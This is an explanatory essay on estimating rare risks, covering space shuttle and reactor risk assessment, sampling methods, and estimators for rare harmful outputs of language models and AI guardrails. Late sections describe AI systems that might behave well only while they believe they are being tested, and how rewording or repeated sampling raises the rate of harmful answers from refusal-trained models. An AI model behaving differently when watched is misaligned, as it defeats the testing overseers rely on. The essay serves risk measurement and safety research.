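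Feynman preferred to start from the records. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, and special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. For the main engines, he counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed the next 250,000 seconds would include at least one more surprise. An engine runs about 500 seconds per flight, so this gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine on each flight.

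The table compares these figures with others that Benjamin and colleagues collected.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Risk of losing the crew per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Judgement with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1986 | Engineers, quoted by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| 1986 | Managers, quoted by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
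| 1995 | PRA of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, without integrating the shuttle's elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

The second loss, of Columbia, came in 2003. Hamlin and colleagues note that two losses in the first 129 flights, or 1 in 65, agree well with their estimate of 1 in 85. This comparison is a weak test of their model. They built it after both accidents and updated some of its failure rates with shuttle data, so a large disagreement would have been surprising. They also estimated the risk of the shuttle as it was in 2009, after many improvements, whereas the 129 flights include earlier versions. Two losses in 129 flights are also consistent with any constant risk per flight from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 18.

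NASA's analysts later used PRA to re-estimate the risk of the early flights, drawing on everything learned since. Benjamin and colleagues give a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. They estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the real risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. A 2011 report by collectSPACE on an internal NASA study gives slightly higher figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If those figures are right, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or the later estimates are somewhat too high.

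Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that cold could make the O-rings fail, and before the Columbia accident that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call these risks underappreciated rather than unknown. A PRA could have included both scenarios, but it would have needed realistic probabilities for them.

### What a short record can test

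Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had completed 24 flights without losing a crew. The probability of this was 79% if the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 per flight was right, and almost 100% if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates should therefore have been only 56% confident in the managers' after those flights. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times more likely under the engineers' estimate, which moved the odds to nearly 800 to 1 in its favour. A single accident can thus discredit a very low estimate, even though a short safe record is weak evidence for distinguishing a small risk from a tiny one.

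Future reactors will be even harder to judge. Suppose a designer calculates a core-damage frequency of one in a million per year, and 100 reactors of that design run for 60 years each. The expected number of accidents is 0.006. If the true frequency were a hundred times higher, there would still be a 55% chance of no accident in all that time.

Engineers can test the inputs much sooner. A type of pump that fails once in a thousand starts will fail often enough across an industry for engineers to estimate its failure rate. Partial failures can also reveal errors in the model. Hot gas had eroded the shuttle's O-rings on earlier flights, although the designers had intended no erosion. In an experiment, a ring had failed at three times the depth of this erosion, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under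 its normal load. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could be confident that it would not be three times as deep on the next one.

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for whatever a PRA has missed or underestimated. They base it partly on rockets, which fail often enough to provide statistics. Among the first five launches of each new system, 21 of 75 failed (28%), compared with about 7% of all launches. In a 2014 version of the paper, they suggest a margin equal to the calculated risk for a carefully managed system with familiar technology. For new technology built under heavy time pressure, by managers who care about cost or schedule at least as much as safety, they suggest a margin of four times the calculated risk. With the larger margin, a calculated risk of 1 in 500 becomes 1 in 100.

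These multipliers are rough, and most of the data behind them come from spaceflight. They are still more realistic than a margin of zero, which an engineer assumes when comparing the unadjusted PRA result with a limit.

It is less clear how quickly the margin should shrink with experience. Benjamin and colleagues fit a smooth curve on which a new vehicle's total risk halves about every 40 flights. But Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and dropped substantially only after NASA had learned what to fix from major events such as the two accidents. The risk also rose at times. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that this raised total risk by about 80%.

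### Regulation in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have used these calculations for decades. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that overall measures of risk could inform the NRC's decisions but were not a formal requirement. They became one for plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors that the NRC completed in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

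Under *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations, every such plant needs a PRA, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two. The operator must update it at least every five years. The rule also keeps an older, more cautious method for a selected list of serious accidents, known as design-basis accidents, so the NRC does not rely on an average alone. For these accidents, the applicant must assume that only equipment classed as safety-related and certain staff actions are available, and show by conservative calculation that the plant still meets the safety criteria.

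The rule sets no numerical limit on overall risk. The eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives acceptable to the NRC, but does not specify whether to compare a mean or a percentile with those objectives. Some regulators in other countries set explicit limits on the frequency of core damage or of large radioactive releases, while others treat such numbers as aids to a decision.

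A second set of changes follows from a May 2025 executive order that directed the NRC to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks" and to use fixed thresholds based on data where feasible. In response, the NRC proposed a rule in 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would formally separate design-basis events from rarer ones that need less conservative analysis. Draft guidance would sort events mainly by the frequency of the initiating event. The NRC considered using the frequency of the whole accident sequence instead, but that would typically require a full risk assessment, which it did not want to impose on applicants under its older rules.

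The frequency of an initiating event is easier to estimate, but it leaves out the rest of the event tree. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 100 years and the safety systems fail to cope with one leak in ten million. Leaks then cause an accident once in a billion years. Suppose also that a flood happens once in 100,000 years but disables the backup pumps half the time, causing an accident once in 200,000 years. Ranking the two by initiating-event frequency makes the leak look a thousand times as important as the flood, although the flood causes 5,000 times as many accidents. The draft guidance also includes qualitative criteria, which could catch the flood if someone has noticed that it would reach the pumps.

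## Sampling, and the problem of rare harm

When there are too many combinations to add up, a computer can simulate a random selection of them, which is called the Monte Carlo method. For the drug, it would pick a theory at random according to the posterior weights, then whether the patient has the allergy, then whether a reaction follows. After many repetitions, the share of simulated patients with a reaction estimates the averaged harm probability. This works well for common harms, but when harm is rare, almost every simulated patient is fine and provides very little information.

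### Counting simulated harms

If the true probability of harm is p, a draw that counts as 1 for harm and 0 otherwise has a variance of p × (1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the typical error, and dividing that by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) / p = √((1 − p) / (n × p)).

For the drug, where p is 1.18%, estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 8,400 draws. For a harm with a probability of one in a million, it takes 1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.1²), or about 100 million. Both simulations need to produce about 100 harms, because the relative error is roughly 1 / √(n × p), and n × p is the expected number of harms.

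Sometimes one can skip the last random step, simulating the reaction. After the computer picks a theory and an allergy status, one can look up the drug's risk for that pairing in the table of four terms, and then average these risks over all the draws. That cuts the number of draws from 8,400 to about 1,400. One can't do this when the only way to find out what happens is to run the whole system.

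If no harm occurs in any draw, the estimate is zero, but the true probability may not be. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which n safe draws in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/n. The same rule applies to real trials, so 3,000 uses without harm show only that the risk is probably below one in 1,000.

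In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) retrained a language model to write code for comparing secret passwords whose running time does not leak information. Two thousand outputs from either the original or the retrained model typically contain no failures. By the 3/n rule, each model probably fails less than 0.15% of the time, which does not show whether the retraining helped. Telling the two failure rates apart took a few hundred thousand outputs.

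### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes harm common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Instead of drawing each case x from its real distribution p, one draws it from another distribution q, called the proposal, under which harm occurs more often. Each harmful case then counts as p(x) / q(x) instead of 1:

P(H) ≈ (1/n) × Σ (over draws that end in harm) p(x) / q(x).

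If the proposal q makes a case ten times as common as it is under p, each occurrence counts as a tenth. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every harmful case that p can.

Suppose the pressure in a storage tank follows a bell curve, and the tank bursts if the pressure is more than 5 standard deviations above average. The probability of this is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling would need about 350 million draws to estimate it within 10%. Now move the whole bell curve up so that it is centred on 5. About half of the draws end in a burst, and the weight of a draw at pressure x is

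p(x) / q(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x).

A burst at exactly 5 counts as about 3.7 millionths, and a burst at 6 as 25 billionths. Because the weights vary, the estimate still has some error. The average squared weight is 6.68 times the square of the true probability, so the relative error is √(5.68/n). Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes about 570 draws, some 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

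The best possible proposal is the original distribution restricted to the cases where harm occurs, as *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) notes. Every draw would then end in harm and have the same weight, equal to the probability of harm, so one draw would give the exact answer. But writing down this proposal requires already knowing that probability, so in practice people look for proposals that approximate it.

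A poor proposal can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the tank also collapses if the pressure falls more than 4 standard deviations below average. The probability of this is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times that of a burst. An analyst who thought only of bursts and kept the proposal centred on 5 would draw many harmful outcomes with well-behaved weights, and would report a risk of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, give or take 10%. The chance that any given draw lands in the region of collapse is about one in 10¹⁹, so in practice none will. The method is still right on average, but only because such a draw would have a weight of more than 100 trillion.

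A partial remedy is to take a tenth of the draws from the original distribution, so that no weight can exceed 10. But it would still take about 300,000 draws to produce one collapse on average, so a run of 570 would almost certainly produce none. An analyst who knew about the collapses could add a second proposal centred on −4.

Reichherzer and colleagues found the same failure in a real model. On one coding task, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. Two versions of importance sampling gave estimates of 1.3% and 1.6% of that rate, and their 95% intervals went no higher than 2.6% of it. None of the failing programs from the direct count appeared among the failures in the sample they examined. They could detect the underestimate only because they had done the direct count, which importance sampling is supposed to make unnecessary.

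### Reaching rare harm in steps

Subset simulation needs no proposal. It splits one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. For the tank, a pressure above 1.28 has a probability of one in ten. Given that, a pressure above 2.33 also has a probability of one in ten, and so on through 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Given a pressure above 4.75, the chance that it is above 5 is 28.7%. Multiplying the steps gives

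P(burst) = 0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

Nobody has to know these levels in advance. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a version called adaptive multilevel splitting, which finds them along the way. With 1,000 draws per level, it could work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 pressures and set the first level where the highest 100 begin.
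2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each copy at random without letting it fall below the level.
4. Set the next level in the same way, and continue until the levels reach 5.

The third step uses a Markov chain, a random walk in which the next position depends only on the current one. The computer proposes a small change in pressure and rejects it if the new value is below the level. Otherwise, it always accepts a change to a more probable value, and accepts a change to a value a third as probable one time in three. In the long run, the walk visits each pressure above the level in proportion to its probability.

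If the draws at each level were independent, about 40,000 would be enough to estimate the risk of a burst to within 10%. In practice more are needed, because the copies start out identical and take time to spread out, but the total is still a tiny fraction of 350 million.

Subset simulation needs a measure of how close each case is to harm, and it can miss harms that this measure does not track. If the tank collapses at low pressure, a simulation that keeps the highest pressures moves away from the cases that cause the collapse. Some harms have no near misses. If a program crashes only when someone enters one particular number, entering a neighbouring number may give no sign that a crash was close.

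### Sampling theories

The drug simulation began by picking a theory according to its posterior weight. These weights are easy to calculate for two theories, but nobody can calculate them for billions, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over every theory. A Markov chain needs only the ratio of two theories' weights, in which the denominator cancels. That ratio can be calculated from the two theories' priors and the probability each theory assigns to the data.

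For the drug, theory 1 has nine times the weight of theory 2. A chain at theory 2 always accepts a move to theory 1, while a chain at theory 1 accepts a move to theory 2 one time in nine. The chain therefore spends nine-tenths of its time at theory 1, in proportion to that theory's weight. But when a chain moves through a large space of theories by small changes, it may never cross from one group of plausible theories to another if all the theories in between fit the data badly. Its results will look stable even though it has sampled only one group. Starting several chains in different places helps if one of them starts near the group that the others miss.

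Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of theories and updates it as data arrive. Suppose the population has 900 copies of theory 1 and 100 of theory 2, and a patient has a serious reaction. The computer weights each copy by the probability it gave to the reaction, then draws a new population according to those weights. The new population will have about 530 copies of theory 1 and 470 of theory 2. If a theory loses its last copy, no later evidence can bring it back unless the computer also uses a Markov chain to change copies of one theory into another.

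Even perfect draws from the posterior can miss a dangerous theory. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing harm under a theory with a weight of 0.001, and is safe under every other theory. The averaged harm probability is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05%. A sample of 100 theories will leave out the dangerous one with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the estimated risk will then be zero. If the sample includes it once, the estimate will be 0.5%, which is ten times too high. A guardrail with a limit of one in 10,000 ought to block this action, but with 100 draws it would let the action through about nine times out of ten.

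Simulating a million outcomes for each of the 100 theories would not help, because the error comes from the choice of theories. It would take about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including the dangerous theory, and about 100,000 to estimate its contribution within 10%. The cautious bound is just as vulnerable to this error. If its cutoff is low enough to keep theories with a weight of 0.001, the bound should be 50%, but calculating it from only the sampled theories would usually give zero.

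Importance sampling works here too. If the computer picks the dangerous theory half the time and gives it a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, 100 draws are enough to estimate its contribution within 10%. But someone has to know where to look for dangerous theories before sampling them.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

The same arithmetic applies to road testing. A self-driving car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) say that validating a self-driving system on real roads would take billions of miles and endanger the public. They instead simulated a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret its sensor data, on a highway with other traffic.

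The randomness in such a simulation comes from the other drivers. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) describes a simpler case in which another car changes lanes and its movements are random. It chooses a proposal using the cross-entropy method, which runs a first batch of simulations, finds those that ended in a crash or came closest to one, and adjusts the proposal to make similar movements more common. Repeating this gradually shifts the simulated traffic towards the most dangerous behaviour that real drivers might plausibly show.

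O'Kelly and colleagues also adjusted their proposal as they went. Their method was 2 to 20 times as fast as plain sampling, and 10 to 300 times as fast as real-world testing for each processor they used. This gain is useful but far smaller than the factor of 600,000 for the tank. Crashes can happen in many ways, and no simple formula shows where the dangerous traffic is.

The estimated probability of an accident also depends on the model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in more sharply than simulated ones, O'Kelly and colleagues would get a precise estimate that doesn't match the real probability.

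### Rare outputs of language models

Language models now answer so many questions that very rare failures matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of estimators for this problem, using much smaller models with one, two or four layers. They measured how often a model given random text would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. They then selected tokens with probabilities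 between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimator only 65,536 runs, so few that plain sampling would probably not produce the token even once.

They tested four estimators. Two were forms of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. The other two extrapolated from ordinary inputs to rare ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be.

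Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. The importance sampling method that treated each input token separately did better on the smaller models. The one that used a Markov chain to change tokens in combination did better on the larger models, perhaps because their behaviour depends more on how tokens interact.

However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, partly because many estimates were zero and their score did not work for zeros. They fitted the adjustment using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu retested the methods on the same data with a score that also works for zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because it had found no input that produced them.

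Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting on the activations. Its estimates were usually closer to the truth than those of quadratic logit decomposition, which tended to overestimate. But quadratic logit decomposition did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. An estimator that tends to overestimate might be a reasonable choice for a guardrail. The true probabilities are themselves estimates from 4.3 billion inputs, and they are rough for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times.

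### Estimating harm without finding an example

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, which aims to estimate the risk of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. A hash function shows why this might be possible. It turns any input into a string of digits that looks random. Finding an input that produces one chosen string is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the string's probability as zero, but the probability is easy to estimate if we treat the output as random.

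The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this to AI systems that might behave well only while they think someone is testing them. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, but perhaps too rarely for testers to see it happen. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour would still be much higher than that of a system that could cause a catastrophe only by accident, so even a rough estimate might be enough to distinguish them.

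In one example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is active one time in 100, multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰. Multiplying assumes that the features are independent, the same assumption that made two identical pumps look a hundred times safer than they were. If one input in a billion activated all 20 together, the estimate would be too low by a factor of at least 10³¹.

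The Alignment Research Center gives its own example of how this problem can arise. A network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, then calculates it again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. But a method that models one layer at a time loses the information about where the first answer came from, so it treats the answers as independent coin tosses and estimates that they agree half the time. When the Center published this example, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

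*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that outperforms plain sampling in a simple setting, networks with four hidden layers and random weights. The method calculates how the average, the spread and other features of the activations change from layer to layer, instead of running inputs through the network. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling with that much compute would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

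So far this works well only for untrained networks. Training makes some combinations of weights far more common than they would be by chance, and the method cannot account for them. Wu and colleagues think that extending it to trained networks will probably require information about how training shaped the weights.

### Different answers to the same question

The small models in these tests always gave the same output for the same input. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one question can get many different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random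 sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To estimate these probabilities from fewer answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which made harmful answers more common. They used this version as the proposal and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The results generally matched those of plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

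These comparisons cannot show how accurate the method is for very rare answers. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a reference set of 10,000 answers will contain one on average, so the estimate from that set has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference set contained no harmful answers. For one request to the model Phi-4, they report a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by plain sampling. They also used another language model to classify answers as harmful, so its mistakes affect all their estimates.

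Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, chose events whose probabilities they could find in other ways, some as low as one in a billion. They retrained a model to serve as the proposal. For the events that were easiest to verify, with probabilities below one in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate, however, the estimates could still be wrong by a factor of about 16.

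Liu and colleagues use a relative of subset simulation that needs no proposal distribution. They generate many answers in parallel with the original model, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations. Promising groups get more copies and crowded groups get fewer, while the total weight of each group stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the groups are formed. A single estimate may still be unreliable, since a method that usually returns zero and occasionally returns a large number can also be right on average.

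Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate instead. Retraining changes a model's token probabilities. They reverse this change and keep going in the same direction until failures become common. They then measure the failure rate and how fast it is changing, and extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the retrained model to estimate its failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. On the task where importance sampling had failed badly, the estimate was only 31% too high. But the failure rate doesn't always follow a straight line, and on another task the estimate was about eight times too low.

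### From a small test to millions of users

A developer also needs to know how often harm will occur across all the questions that users will ask, and a small test may miss the riskiest ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the probability that each test question produces a harmful answer and looks at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

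Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of this highest probability often follows a power law in the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. They fit this trend to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

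They tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

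A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to determine whether a risk near a threshold is above or below it. The forecasts also depend on ten questions, so a different test set could give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts only up to a few hundred thousand questions, and they assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did.

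People who want a harmful answer may try several wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model that would answer it. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. A forecast based on the original wording would be of little use for estimating the risk from someone willing to try 25 others.

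## Learned approximations and AI guardrails

Sampling can take thousands of draws for a single question, and a guardrail that checks everything an AI system does may have only a moment for each check. Designers therefore look for an approximation that needs less computation than the full posterior, usually a neural network trained in advance. It needs less because it leaves theories out or describes them crudely. If it omits a theory that predicts harm, the estimated risk will be too low.

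### One theory or a handful

The substitute for the posterior that needs the least computation is the single theory with the highest weight. Finding it takes a search but no sum over theories. Ordinary neural network training works similarly. It adjusts the network's internal numbers until they fit the data well, and the network then uses that one setting for every prediction. In the drug example, keeping only the highest-weight theory leaves out theory 2, and a faster computer would not change that, because theory 1 would still have the highest weight.

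An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network learns its own theory, and the ensemble averages their predictions. If one training run in ten produces a theory that predicts harm, the chance that an ensemble contains no such theory is 59% with five networks and 35% with ten. How often training finds a theory depends on how easy it is to find, which may have little to do with its posterior weight. Networks with the same design and data also tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

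A designer can search for the missing theory by training one more network to predict as much harm as possible while fitting the data about as well as the others. If the network fits the data and predicts harm, the data do not rule that harm out. Its prediction is a rough version of the cautious bound and has the same weakness, because a flexible enough network could fit all the past data and still predict that the next patient will die.

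### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest match from a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the simple distribution and p is the posterior, the divergence is

KL(q, p) = Σ q × ln(q / p),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous unknowns. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise.

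Nobody can calculate p directly, because of the denominator in Bayes' rule. But the denominator is the same for every q, so one can drop it and choose the q that maximises

Σ q × [ln(prior × probability of the data) − ln q].

Statisticians call this the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it never exceeds the logarithm of the denominator, the overall probability of the data.

This method can leave out a dangerous theory even when the theory has a lot of weight. Suppose an allergy test has cleared the patient, and the doctor is slightly unsure of the exact risk under each theory. The posterior for the natural logarithm of the risk then has two peaks, one at a risk of 0.1% with 90% of the probability and one at 5% with the other 10%. Each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correct average risk is 0.60%. The table shows what happens if the doctor approximates this posterior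 with a single bell curve.

| Bell curve | Divergence from the posterior | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only the peak at 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.10% |
| Covers only the peak at 5% | 2.30 | 5.1% |
| Has the same mean and spread as the whole posterior | 12.5 | 0.30% |

Variational inference picks the first curve, so its estimate is a sixth of the true risk. The formula averages over q, so it heavily penalises a curve that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, as the wide curve does between the peaks. Leaving out a peak adds very little to the divergence, because q is close to zero there. If the two peaks held 60% and 40% of the probability, the method would still pick a curve covering only the first peak, with a divergence of 0.51. It would estimate the risk at 0.10%, when the correct average would be about 2.1%.

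Swapping p and q in the formula would favour the wide curve, but that curve gives only half the correct risk. Finding it also requires computing averages over the posterior, which the method was meant to avoid. A family of distributions with two peaks could describe this posterior perfectly, but the search for the best match might still fail, because if it starts near the first peak it may not detect the second.

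Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose using the ELBO to monitor AI systems after deployment. Their framework treats the risks from a system's data, hardware and models as latent states, infers them from how the system behaves, and restricts the system's use of whichever component looks risky. It summarises each risk with the statistics of a bell curve. If odd behaviour had two very different explanations, one harmless and one serious, a single bell curve could not describe both well.

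### Amortised inference

In amortised inference, a designer trains a network once to turn data into an approximate posterior. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network can then answer many questions in a fraction of a second each.

One way to train the network is with simulations. The computer picks a theory of the drug according to the priors and simulates a hospital's records under that theory. The network then estimates the probability that each theory produced them. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right theory. Over many simulated hospitals, the exact posterior gets the best average score, so training moves the network towards it.

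But this kind of score is not very sensitive to mistakes about rare harm. A network that estimates a probability of 55% for an event whose true probability is 50% loses 0.0050 points on average. If it estimates 1 in 10,000 for a harm whose true probability is 1 in 1,000, it loses only 0.0014 points on average. A network with limited training therefore improves its score more by correcting a small error about a coin toss than by correcting a tenfold underestimate of a rare harm. Designers can give questions about harm more weight in training if they know which questions to include.

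A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, performs amortised inference over theories with many parts, such as causal diagrams. It builds a theory one part at a time. It is trained to build each theory with probability proportional to the theory's prior multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory, which again avoids computing the denominator in Bayes' rule.

The name GFlowNet comes from an analogy with water flowing through branching pipes. Suppose a theory has two yes-or-no features. The two theories that include the first feature have weights of 12 and 6, and the two that lack it have weights of 1 each. The flow should then be 18 through the branch that includes the feature and 2 through the branch that lacks it, so the network should include the feature nine times in ten. When it does, it should choose between the two theories on that branch in the ratio 12 to 6. Bengio and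 colleagues cite a 2022 GFlowNet that learned causal diagrams as an early example of training a network to approximate a posterior.

Unlike a single bell curve, a GFlowNet can represent any number of separate peaks. However, it learns how much weight to give a theory by building that theory and checking it against the data. If it has never built the theory that predicts harm, or a similar one, nothing in training directs more flow toward that theory. Designers can make it explore more widely, but with billions of theories, it will never build most of them.

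### The Scientist AI proposal

In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The correct conditional probabilities would be the single best solution to the training objective, so more computing power should bring the system closer to them.

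The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes the parts in more detail. The central part is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and some context and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return a probability of 0.05.

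The training data would separate established facts from things that people have said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that the website made the claim. The truth of the claim would be a latent variable, and the Predictor would have to estimate the probability that it is true from all the evidence. This is meant to stop the system from repeating claims just because people often write them.

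The Predictor can answer in a single pass, but Bengio and colleagues warn that such answers may be inconsistent with one another. For a more careful answer, it works with a second network called the Explainer:

1. The Explainer proposes a few latent statements that bear on the question, such as "the patient has the allergy" and "the drug builds up in the liver".
2. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are, and the computer randomly sets each to true or false according to those probabilities.
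3. The Predictor estimates the probability of harm given those settings.
4. The system repeats this with other settings and other sets of statements, and averages the results.

Exact marginalisation would require every combination of every relevant statement, which is intractable, so the Explainer picks out the ones that seem most useful.

If the Explainer never proposes the allergy, the Predictor should still allow for it when estimating the risk for a patient whose allergy status is unknown. But that estimate would rely on the kind of quick guess that the averaging was meant to improve. Bengio and colleagues guard against some omissions by requiring the Explainer to consider whether any claim quoted in a question is true. If the question mentions a published warning about liver damage, for example, liver damage has to be one of the latent statements. This requirement does not cover dangers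 that nobody has mentioned.

The Predictor also supplies the probabilities that the guardrail uses to calculate the excess log-odds of harm. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates that the steps have a 55% chance of working and that telling the user this has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the system doesn't answer.

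The same network makes both estimates, so the guardrail will also miss any danger that the network misses. Bengio and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough to allow for the network's errors, and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. They leave measuring those errors to future work.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would add more than a set amount to the log-odds of harm, as judged by the exact posterior. They sort all possible Predictors into groups according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply a group's share. They prove that

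P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. At any point in training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the dangerous share of all the groups combined is also at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem does not establish that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their chatbot example, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

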